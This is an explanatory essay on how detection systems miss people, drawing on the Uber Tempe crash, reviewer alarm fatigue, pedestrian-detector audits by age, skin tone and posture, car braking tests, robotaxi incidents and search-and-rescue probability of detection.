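A system can fail someone its detector found, even if the detector passed every test. In a typical system, a threshold discards low-scoring boxes, a tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame, a planner decides whether each tracked object matters, and sometimes a person has to approve the result. Each step can lose people, and the losses compound. If the detector reports 92 of 100 people, the tracker keeps 95% of those, and a reviewer accepts 88% of those that remain, about 77 people get a response.

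Many of these losses come from rules meant to remove false alarms. A tracker may wait for three detections in a row before it treats an object as real, because shadows rarely cause several false detections in a row. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian in each frame with a probability of 0.74, independently of the other frames. Over ten frames, it will almost certainly find the pedestrian at least once, but there is a 9.5% chance that it never does so three times in a row. After one second of video that chance is below 0.1%, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour has travelled 14 metres by then.

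### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs.

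| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
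| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Each time it reclassified a woman walking steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It could have predicted the crossing from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. An evaluator who counted any detection at her position would have given the system almost perfect recall.

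When the software finally calculated that she was in the car's path, avoiding her required very hard braking. In such cases, the software held the brakes back for one second to give itself time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

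The delay mattered less than the lost history. The car was about 22 metres from her 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started braking then, within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 miles an hour. But 3.9 seconds before impact it was 74 metres away and needed only about 41 metres to stop within the same limits, so a correct path prediction at that point would have been enough to avoid the crash.

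Two other safeguards failed. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming perfect sensors, and found that with this braking on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The operator was streaming video on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight of operators as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

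### What false alarms do to reviewers

Search systems also rely on people. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a design in which a drone stops and alerts its operator when a detection's confidence passes the higher of two thresholds, and the operator has to approve the suspected target. If the operator rejects a real person, the system misses that person even though the detector found them.

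Much of the evidence on how people respond to frequent alarms comes from hospitals. Fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care require any action, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. Staff can become desensitised and respond late or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* reports delayed responses and says that more than half of nurses silence or disable alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the problem to setting thresholds very low to miss as little as possible.

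There is less evidence that alarm fatigue harms patients. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* found only weak correlations between nurses' alarm fatigue and their reasons for leaving care undone. Many of the alarms nurses hear are correct readings that need no response, and these may wear people down differently from false detections, such as a tree stump mistaken for a person.

Reviewers also face the problem that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated baggage. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 later comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report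 one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not measurably change. The effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which reviewers in the field seldom do. It was also larger in small studies, which suggests that the pooled figure is somewhat too high.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, they missed 12%. The setting changed as well as the share of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal screening.

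A detector can help here, because it makes real people more common in what the reviewer looks at. In the earlier drone example, a person is in one image patch in 1,000 but in about 9% of the patches that the detector reports. Lowering the threshold makes real people rarer among the reports again. Suppose the detector from the table of 100 people examines 100,000 images. At a threshold of 0.5 it reports 84 people, and about a third of its reports are real. At 0.2 it reports 92 people, and about 9% are real. If reviewers wrongly reject real people at the radiologists' rates, 12% in the first case and 30% in the second, the team finds about 74 people at the higher threshold and 64 at the lower one. The lower threshold finds more people only if reviewers reject fewer than about 20% of the real people it reports.

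Making reviewers more careful has proved difficult. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists attempts that failed, such as forcing people to wait before answering or showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. The researchers had more success when they mixed 50 images with a known target, each followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary ones. People then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Airports use a similar method, projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags.

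The gain was mostly limited to targets that resembled the inserted ones. A search team that inserts pictures of people standing in the open will therefore probably not get much better at finding people lying under branches. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases did no better than having two people read every image. Even when inserted images don't improve performance, they are useful for measuring how many people the reviewers reject.

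### Do repeated looks make misses vanish?

Some misses in a single video frame hardly matter, because the detector gets another chance a thirtieth of a second later and a tracker can fill the gap. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies misses of this kind, where the detector finds the object in the frames just before and after the failure. But *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that detections close together in time are highly correlated, while standard tracking models assume that misses are independent.

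The table shows how much it matters whether a miss in one frame is likely to be followed by a miss in the next. That likelihood differs between rows, but in every row the detector misses 26% of people in any one frame.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Missed for 10 frames (⅓ second) | Missed for 30 frames (1 second) | Missed for 120 frames (4 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% (independent) | 1 in 700,000 | Practically never | Practically never |
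| 95% | 16% | 6% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 24% | 19% | 8% |
| 100% | 26% | 26% | 26% |

A developer cannot work out from a per-frame miss rate which row applies. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a car's perception is safe, explains that harm comes from sequences of errors, while a detector produces errors one frame at a time. A developer therefore has to link per-frame errors to harmful sequences, and that link can vary with the driving conditions. The most direct check is to count the people in labelled video whom the detector missed for a whole second.

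The crossing signal that Aly and ElAarag designed shows how the independence assumption can affect a result. When its camera detects a child, an older person or a disabled person on the crossing with less than four seconds left, the signal adds three seconds, up to twice. In 10,000 simulated crossings, the share of pedestrians still in the road when the signal expired fell from 9.1% to 2.6%, and the signal added time in only 12.1% of crossings.

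The simulation draws its 26% chance of a miss afresh for every frame. In four seconds the detector has about 120 chances, so the result is practically that of a detector that never misses anybody. Suppose instead that the detector misses the same 26% of people in every frame. They would be stranded as often as with an ordinary signal, and the overall rate would be

0.26 × 9.1% + 0.74 × 2.6% ≈ 4.3%

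The signal would then prevent 53% of strandings instead of 71%. Even that figure assumes that the people the detector misses walk as fast as everyone else. A wheelchair or walking frame can make someone both slower and harder to detect, and if everyone at risk of being stranded were among the undetected 26%, the signal would prevent no strandings. The stranding rate is likely between 2.6% and 9.1%, and only video of real crossings can narrow that range. Aly and ElAarag call for such video and acknowledge that their simulation leaves out vehicles that block the camera's view.

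Their signal also stops treating a person as present after ten frames without a detection. If misses are independent, ten in a row almost never happen, but a van that hides a wheelchair user for half a second is enough to cause them.

### A second sensor

The same reasoning applies to adding a sensor. If two sensors miss a share m₁ and m₂ of people, and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

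m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If a report from either sensor is enough, two sensors that each miss 10% of people together miss 1% when their errors are independent and 5.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. A developer who wants fewer false alarms may require a report from both sensors. The system then misses 19% of people with independent errors and 14.5% with the correlated ones, both worse than the 10% that one sensor misses alone.

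Adding a second detector to the same camera gives the least protection; a thermal camera would add more. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) ran three detectors with quite different designs on drone photographs they had darkened. At the darkest setting, which they compare to dim dusk, none of the three found anyone. In their test on 300 real night photographs, 2 of 759 people were detected.

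Sensor errors can also be correlated because of the software that combines the sensors' data. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the woman, but each time the software changed how it classified her, it discarded the tracking history from both sensors.

### When the system is unsure

When Uber's software could not classify an object, it assumed the object was stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. A safer default is to assume that an unidentified object near the road might move into the road. The car can slow down for such objects instead of always stopping.

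Suppose, as before, that missing a pedestrian in the lane is 400 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, and that easing off the accelerator is a tenth as bad as the stop and prevents half of the harm. Easing off is then worthwhile when the probability that a person is there exceeds about 0.0005, and an emergency stop is better above about 0.0045. If stopping were the only option, the car would brake hard above 0.0025. Adding the milder response therefore protects people the car would otherwise ignore and spares passengers some needless emergency stops.

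Speed matters for the same reason. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 45 miles an hour stops in 29 metres, and from 25 it stops in 9. After the crash, Uber limited its tests to 25 miles an hour, removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it is less clear whether that would hold at 45 miles an hour.

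Even after a vehicle has stopped, moving again can be dangerous. The robotaxi in San Francisco hit the woman and then dragged her. After a possible collision, the safer default is for the vehicle to stay where it is until somebody has found out where the person is.

A drone team that searches again at the same hour and angle is likely to miss the same people. Flying lower, from another direction or with a thermal camera gives a more independent check. Because the software's results look the same for a missed person as for empty ground, the team should mark ground photographed in poor light as unsearched, even if the software has processed every image.

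For an armed force, the equivalent default is to hold off. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a civilian is near a target. If a detector with 70% recall reports nobody, the chance falls to 3.2%. If smoke or darkness cuts recall to 20%, the chance falls only to 8.2%, which is hardly a reason to go ahead. The calculation depends on recall in the conditions at that moment, which is one more reason to test the detector separately in each condition.

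### Logging and investigating misses

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's software had logged every change in the woman's classification and predicted path. A log of final reports would have shown only an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Developers should therefore keep low-scoring detections, dropped tracks and alarms that reviewers rejected. They also need to keep some of this data from ordinary operation, because a recorder triggered by a collision saves nothing when a car fails to detect a pedestrian but doesn't hit them.

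Software can search the logs for likely misses. *Failing to Learn* (2017) compares the detector's output with a tracker's and flags places where the tracker expects an object but the detector reports none. Trackers make mistakes too, so a trained classifier separates the real misses from the tracker's errors. When a person first appears in the log 15 metres ahead on a straight, open road, developers can check earlier frames to see how long the person was visible before the detector found them. Developers can also check places where lidar shows an object but the camera software does not.

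None of these methods finds a person whom every part of the system missed throughout. Finding such misses requires knowing from another source that someone was there. Search teams often know this about their own members, who appear in the photographs. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports that a detector run on images from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people. Comparing the team's GPS tracks with the detector's reports after every flight would give a rough estimate of recall in that day's light and terrain. The estimate would probably be too high, since searchers tend to be upright and brightly dressed. Carmakers can compare their logs with police and hospital reports, but after a strike, armed forces often carry out no review that could serve the same purpose.

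Someone also has to review the recordings of operators. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 its checks caught 18 of them breaking the rules on phones. But the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. The operator in the Tempe crash spent about a third of that drive looking down, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of her before the crash.

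Once developers find a miss, they can replay it on new software. Uber did this with a version from September 2018, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had changed the software with this crash in mind, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. Volvo's approach of varying the walking speed and crossing angle better tests whether a fix works for other pedestrians. Replays should also include ordinary drives with nobody in the road, to count the false alarms that the fix adds.

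## Evidence from pedestrian detection

Uber's software in Tempe detected the woman but then mishandled the detection. Research on pedestrian detectors mostly concerns the earlier step of drawing a usable box around a person. Four audits between 2019 and 2025 compared how often detectors do this for different groups of people. The gap between adults and children persisted as the audits grew larger, but the gap between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people did not.

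### Skin tone and tight boxes

The earliest of the four, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, ran eight versions of two standard detectors on American street photographs. The researchers grouped pedestrians by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to grade how easily skin burns, and counted types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. The test set held 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, all fairly close to the camera. The table gives average precision over the eight versions.

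| Overlap required | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| 0.75 | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| 0.5, partly hidden people left out | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 0.75, partly hidden people left out | 74.6 | 62.1 |

The gap in detection scores between lighter- and darker-skinned people is 11 points when a predicted box must overlap the true one by 0.75, but almost zero at the usual threshold of 0.5. This is evidence that the detectors drew looser boxes around darker-skinned people, but hardly any evidence that they missed them more often.

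Leaving out partly hidden people did not close the gap at 0.75, and darkness did not explain it either. A detector trained on the driving images scored higher on darker-skinned people at night, though only 15 of them appeared in the night images. Using a cautious bound, the researchers estimated that confirming a true gap of five points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people, roughly 30 to 40 times as many as they had.

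### Children

Brandão compared 33 detection methods on photographs of people in streets and other urban settings. Of these, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 best methods. Among those 24, the miss rate for children averaged 7 percentage points higher than for adults, or about 1.4 times as high. Women were missed more often than men by 24 of the 33 methods, but the average difference was only one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

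The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because all of them were tested on the same children. There were about 41, so 7 points is about three children. If a few of the 41 happened to be crouching or running, all the methods would tend to miss them. The significance test for age (p = 0.043) treats the methods as the sample, so it does not show whether the result would hold for other children.

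Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 591 children and 19,524 adults in street photographs from Europe and the United States. They ran eight ready-made detectors, four general and four built for pedestrians, without further training. The table gives the percentage of people missed.

| Detector | All adults | All children | Adults by day | Children by day | Adults at night | Children at night |
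|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5 | 26 | 5 | 25 | 7 | 34 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5 | 27 | 5 | 26 | 7 | 34 |
| YOLOX | 13 | 42 | 11 | 41 | 18 | 55 |
| RetinaNet | 14 | 44 | 13 | 42 | 19 | 62 |
| MGAN | 34 | 47 | 28 | 43 | 50 | 69 |
| ALFNet | 37 | 53 | 27 | 49 | 65 | 83 |
| CSP | 38 | 50 | 29 | 47 | 63 | 76 |
| PRNet | 45 | 61 | 35 | 57 | 73 | 93 |
| Average | 24 | 44 | 19 | 41 | 38 | 63 |

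On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Every detector missed a higher share of children than adults on each of the four sets of images, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 comparisons. Faster R-CNN missed 154 of the 591 children (26%), which puts its true miss rate for similar children between about 23% and 30%, compared with 5% for adults. It still detected 94% of people overall, because only 3% of them were children.

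Better detectors reduced misses of adults far more than misses of children. Cascade R-CNN misses 86% fewer adults than CSP but only 47% fewer children, so its miss rate for children is five times its rate for adults, compared with 1.3 times for CSP. Brandão's results suggest a similar pattern, with a higher ratio of child to adult miss rates among the 24 best methods than among all 33. A buyer who looked only at these ratios would choose CSP, which misses nearly twice as many children as Cascade R-CNN.

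Detectors missed many more children at night than by day, 63% against 41%. The average gap in miss rate between children and adults also grew, from 22 percentage points by day to 25 at night. This is weak evidence that darkness widens the gap, since only 71 of the children were photographed at night and three of the eight detectors had a smaller gap in the dark. ALFNet, CSP and PRNet missed so many adults at night that the gap had little room to grow.

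The detectors also missed a larger share of women than men at night, 36.6% compared with 33.2%, although by day they missed 17% of each. All eight detectors showed this difference at night, and for six of them it was statistically significant. The gap also widened as image contrast fell, but the researchers did not establish why night or low contrast should affect women more.

Rain raised the miss rate by about 11 percentage points for both adults and children. The miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which fits a sample of 20, so each missed child would add 5 points to the rate.

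### The missing threshold

Li and colleagues specify that a box must overlap a person by more than half, but they do not give the confidence score above which a box counts. In the threshold sweep by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, ALFNet, CSP and MGAN missed 7%, 13% and 15% of people when every box counted. In the audit by Li and colleagues, the same detectors missed between 34% and 38% of adults. The two studies used different photographs, but the gap suggests that some low-scoring boxes in the audit were discarded before the misses were counted.

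If each detector discarded boxes below its own default score, part of the difference between detectors in the table comes from their settings. Comparing adults and children within one detector is more reliable, because the same threshold applied to both. But the gap between adults and children would also change with the threshold, and the published rates don't show how many of the missed children had a box that scored too low.

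### A skin-tone gap that disappeared

In August 2023, Li and colleagues reported that detectors were also worse at finding darker-skinned people, by about 7.5 points. Press coverage included IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children*, which noted that the work had not yet been peer reviewed. In its release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), King's College London, the university of one of the researchers, attributed the gaps largely to training images that show more lighter-skinned people and added that the bias grew in poor light.

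Later versions of the study, including the one Li and colleagues presented under a new title at a software engineering conference in June 2025, no longer support the claim. The detectors missed 30.2% of lighter-skinned people and 29.7% of darker-skinned people, a difference of 0.44 points in the other direction. At night, they missed lighter-skinned people more often by 3.2 points. In September 2025, the university's page still showed the original figure without a correction.

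The paper does not explain the change, but its results for each detector narrow down the source. The table compares the percentage of people missed in dry weather in an early version and the later one.

| Detector | Lighter-skinned, early | Darker-skinned, early | Lighter-skinned, later | Darker-skinned, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5 | 33.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| RetinaNet | 8.8 | 33.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
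| Faster R-CNN | 4.7 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ALFNet | 34.7 | 37.0 | 34.9 | 36.9 |
| CSP | 52.9 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 57.0 |
| MGAN | 44.5 | 47.9 | 44.7 | 47.8 |
| PRNet | 51.6 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 52.9 |

Two detectors accounted for nearly 90% of the original gap. For the other six, the miss rate for darker-skinned people changed by less than half a percentage point between versions. For YOLOX, one of the two, it fell from 34% to 3.5%, while the rate for lighter-skinned people barely changed. A different confidence threshold would normally change the miss rate for both groups. A mistake in running or scoring those two detectors on some of the images would better explain the pattern, though that is an inference from the numbers.

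The new average also combines detectors whose gaps run in opposite directions. All four general detectors missed more lighter-skinned people, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, while three of the four pedestrian detectors missed more darker-skinned people, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. A carmaker would use one detector rather than the average of eight, so which group is missed more would depend on the detector it picks.

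Together, the revised figures and the 2019 result at an overlap of 0.5 give no good reason to think that detectors in general miss darker-skinned people near the camera. The night figures are based on only 119 darker-skinned people.

### Posture and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked for gaps by posture among their 194,909 pedestrians. The table gives the average gap across their eight detectors, counting only boxes that scored at least 0.25.

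| Missed more often | Compared with | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | Same part visible | 4.7 |
| Legs together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Arms straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 |

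The average detector missed 22.5% of people at that threshold. Given the share of people in each position, this works out at about 26% of people seen from the side, 23% from the front and 19% from behind. Somebody crossing the road in front of a car is usually side-on to it, so detectors most often miss the people in most danger. People with their legs together are usually standing still, as they do at a kerb. One plausible reason detectors miss them more often is that a figure with legs apart is harder to mistake for a post, but the study did not test this.

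The gap for hidden ankles partly reflects how much of the whole body is out of sight, because someone whose ankles are behind a parked car often has hidden knees as well. The small gap for the head probably understates the effect of hiding it, since an eye also counts as hidden when a person faces away, and people facing away are the easiest to find.

For posture, unlike age, the best detector had the smallest gaps in miss rate. Cascade R-CNN missed people with a hidden left ankle 6 percentage points more often than others, compared with 33 points for YOLOv12-X. The gaps also depend on the confidence threshold. For YOLOv12-X, the gap for people standing with their legs together rose from 4.6 points when every box counted to 15.7 at a threshold of 0.75. A developer who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms would therefore miss more of the people who stand this way.

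Further training on CityPersons, a set of pedestrian photographs, narrowed some of YOLOv12-S's detection gaps. At a threshold of 0.25, the gap for a hidden left ankle fell from 33 to 21 points, and the gaps for legs and elbows also shrank. Khoshkdahan and colleagues accurately describe the extra training as reducing bias for most attributes. But the gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points, and the side view is the one a driver has of someone crossing.

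The study did not label age. None of the four audits measured recall for wheelchair users, although Li and colleagues list disability among the attributes future datasets should cover.

### Whether the gap is only a matter of size

Li and colleagues attribute the detection gap between children and adults to children's smaller bounding boxes. In their data, the boxes of children and of undetected people were both smaller than the rest. The training experiments in *Age Should Not Matter*, described earlier, also suggested that size explains the gap.

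Size may not explain the whole gap between children and adults. Brandão found a gap even among people in near view, though the sample included very few children, and they were probably still smaller in the image than the adults. Children also move differently from adults. They run, sit and bend down to pick things up. The gaps by posture persisted among larger pedestrians, so detectors respond to shape as well as size. A direct test would compare children and adults whose boxes have the same height in pixels, but none of the audits reports one.

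Whether a detector misses children because of their size or their shape matters to a developer, because more pixels would fix a size problem and more pictures of children would fix a shape problem. The distinction matters much less for safety, because a car needs the same distance to stop for a child as for an adult.

In the earlier camera example, an adult 60 metres away is 50 pixels tall. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 21 metres to stop, and at that distance the adult is 143 pixels tall and a child 86, both large enough for the audits to count. At 80 kilometres an hour the car needs about 46 metres. The adult is then 65 pixels tall and the child 39, which is below the 50-pixel minimum that Li and colleagues used. On faster roads, these miss rates would therefore leave out children at the distance where the car must detect them to stop in time.

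A child who steps out between parked cars is at once small, seen from the side and partly hidden. The audits measured the effect of each factor on detection separately, and the combined effect is unknown.

### From photographs to cars

Carmakers don't publish the details of their detectors. Jie Zhang, a researcher on the audit of eight detectors, told King's College London that commercial systems usually build on the same open-source software, so they almost certainly have the same biases. At least one driving platform, Apollo from the Chinese company Baidu, uses YOLOX, which missed 42% of children in the audit.

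Brandão was more cautious because a car sees the same pedestrian repeatedly as it approaches, and many self-driving cars also carry lidar. Both should reduce misses. The 26% figure is therefore not the chance that a car fails to notice a child in its path, especially since many of the children in the photographs were still far away.

But neither repeated frames nor lidar removes the gap. A detector that misses a person in one frame is more likely to miss them in the next, so repeated frames help less than they seem to. Lidar should help more with the rise in misses at night than with misses of smaller people, because a child with 60% of an adult's height and width reflects only about 36% as many laser points at the same distance. Ordinary cars with automatic braking often have no lidar and rely on a camera, sometimes with radar.

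### Braking tests

Tests that drive a whole car at a dummy avoid these uncertainties because they record whether the car stops. In 2019 the American Automobile Association tested four sedans at 20 miles an hour in daylight. The cars hit an adult dummy crossing the road in 60% of runs and a child dummy that ran out from between two parked cars in 89%. The child dummy was hidden until late as well as smaller, so size alone may not explain the higher rate. Braking systems have improved since these tests.

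Reflective clothing can make detection worse. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published a test in which three 2023 models drove at 25 miles an hour towards an adult dummy crossing in the dark. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white or reflective clothing. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, and reflective strips of the kind road workers wear did not help either car. The Subaru Forester hit it only once. Three cars are too few to describe the whole market, but the Subaru's result shows that the failure can be avoided with equipment already on sale.

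In a 2022 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared the crash records of cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but she found no reduction on dark roads without street lights.

US rules now address darkness, though not for children. A standard NHTSA issued in April 2024 requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians by day and by night, and originally gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. Its child test, in which a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars, takes place only in daylight. The IIHS's ratings have the same gap, since the daytime test includes a child but the night test introduced in 2022 uses only adults. A car could therefore pass both without anyone checking whether it stops for a child in the dark, the condition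 in which Li and colleagues found miss rates from 34% to 93%.

The federal standard also tests for false alarms. A car has to drive between two parked vehicles, and over a steel plate in the road, without braking hard. These tests limit how far a manufacturer can lower its braking threshold to pass the pedestrian tests, but they cover very few of the causes of needless braking.

### Robotaxis and children

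Evidence about children and self-driving cars in service is thin and comes largely from the companies. In November 2023, The Intercept reported on internal documents from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. One safety assessment warned that the cars might not take extra care around children. Another concluded from simulations that Cruise could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit a child. In one test drive, the car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it with its side mirror at 28 miles an hour, so good recall would not have prevented the collision. Cruise replied that it had the lowest tolerance for the risk of contact with children.

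On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as they emerged and braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. It also said its model of an attentive human driver showed that a person would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. NHTSA opened an investigation, which was to consider whether the car had been careful enough given the school and the time of day.

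If Waymo's account is right, the detector did not miss anyone who was visible to it, and the open question is whether the car should have been going slower. With half a second to react and firm braking, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 miles an hour and less than 4 from 10. A driver who knows that children are arriving at a school can slow down before any of them is visible. Better recall cannot replace this, because it only helps once a child can be detected.

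Waymo's crash statistics are the strongest evidence that robotaxis protect pedestrians in general. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Crashes that injured a pedestrian were 92% less frequent with Waymo's cars. The paper gives no separate rates for children or wheelchair users.

A pooled reduction of that size is possible even if a small group sees no improvement. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians over the same distance, five of them wheelchair users, and the robotaxis injured eight, five of them also wheelchair users. The reduction is 92% overall, 97% for everyone else and zero for wheelchair users. Nothing suggests that this has happened. But police reports usually record a pedestrian's age, so Waymo could at least publish the comparison for children, with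 an interval wide enough to reflect how few such crashes there have been.

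## Evidence from disaster and wilderness search

Search teams have long assumed that they can pass close to a missing person without noticing, and they calculate how likely that is. The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed the method for the US Navy during the Second World War. According to *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, the US Coast Guard first applied it fully to civil searches in the 1950s, and maritime rescue agencies around the world soon adopted it.

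### What an empty search tells a team

Planners give each area on the map two numbers. The probability of area is the chance that the person is there. The probability of detection is the chance that a search would find a person who is there, so it is the recall of the whole search. Suppose the probability of area is 0.6 and the probability of detection is 0.7. The team finds the person with probability 0.42. If it finds nobody, the chance that the person is in the area anyway is

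0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31

If the missing person is a small child, the true probability of detection may be only 0.4. The same calculation then gives 0.36 / 0.76, or about 0.47.

The difference can change where the team goes next. Suppose the other 0.4 is divided equally between two neighbouring valleys. If the probability of detection was 0.7, each valley has a probability of 0.34, and the team should move on. If it was 0.4, each valley has a probability of 0.26, against 0.47 for the area searched. A team that wrongly assumed 0.7 would leave too early.

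After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ships listened for the beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* describes how analysts estimated the effectiveness of each unsuccessful search and updated their map of where the wreck might be. Searchers found the wreck in 2011 in an area where ships had already listened. The silence had misled the analysts, because the beacons had probably failed and hearing nothing was very weak evidence that the wreck was elsewhere.

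A drone team can make the same mistake by using a detector's recall as the probability of detection. Detectors tested by Vinaykumar and Kamasani found about 75% of people in clear mountain photographs. But suppose the trees leave a person visible to the drone only 60% of the time. Suppose also that reviewers wrongly reject 12% of the real people the software reports, which was the radiologists' miss rate in the mammogram study when cancers were common. The probability of detection is then 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.88, or about 0.4.

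### What hides people from drones

*Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) describes how drone crews usually search. They fly back and forth over open ground with the camera pointing down, and go below the treetops where the forest is dense. People then spend hours looking through the images. Some software speeds this up by searching for a particular colour, such as that of the missing person's jacket. Other programs flag pixels that look unlike the rest of the image, and person detectors look for human shapes.

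People can occupy very few pixels in aerial images. If each pixel covers 4 centimetres of ground, an adult lying flat is about 43 pixels long and 12 wide, and a child 1.05 metres tall is about 26 pixels long. An adult standing directly below the camera is about 12 by 6 pixels. In the flights described in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025), recall generally fell as each pixel covered more ground.

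Thermal cameras work in the dark and can pick out people whose clothes match the ground, but only if they are warmer or colder than their surroundings. In FLIR's *Researchers Develop Search and Rescue Technology That Sees Through Forest*, the computer scientist Oliver Bimber explains that sun-heated ground and branches give signals very similar to a person's.

Bimber's group developed airborne optical sectioning to see past leaves. A drone takes many thermal images along its path, and software aligns them to the ground and combines them. Someone lying still appears in the same place in every aligned image, while the branches above shift and blur. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* reports that in 17 field experiments published in 2021, this system found 38 of 42 hidden people and raised one false alarm. With so few people, the true miss rate could be from about 4% to 22%. The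 drone flew at about 35 metres and 1 metre per second, and covered about 6 hectares in eight flights. The method requires people to keep still and be warmer than the ground.

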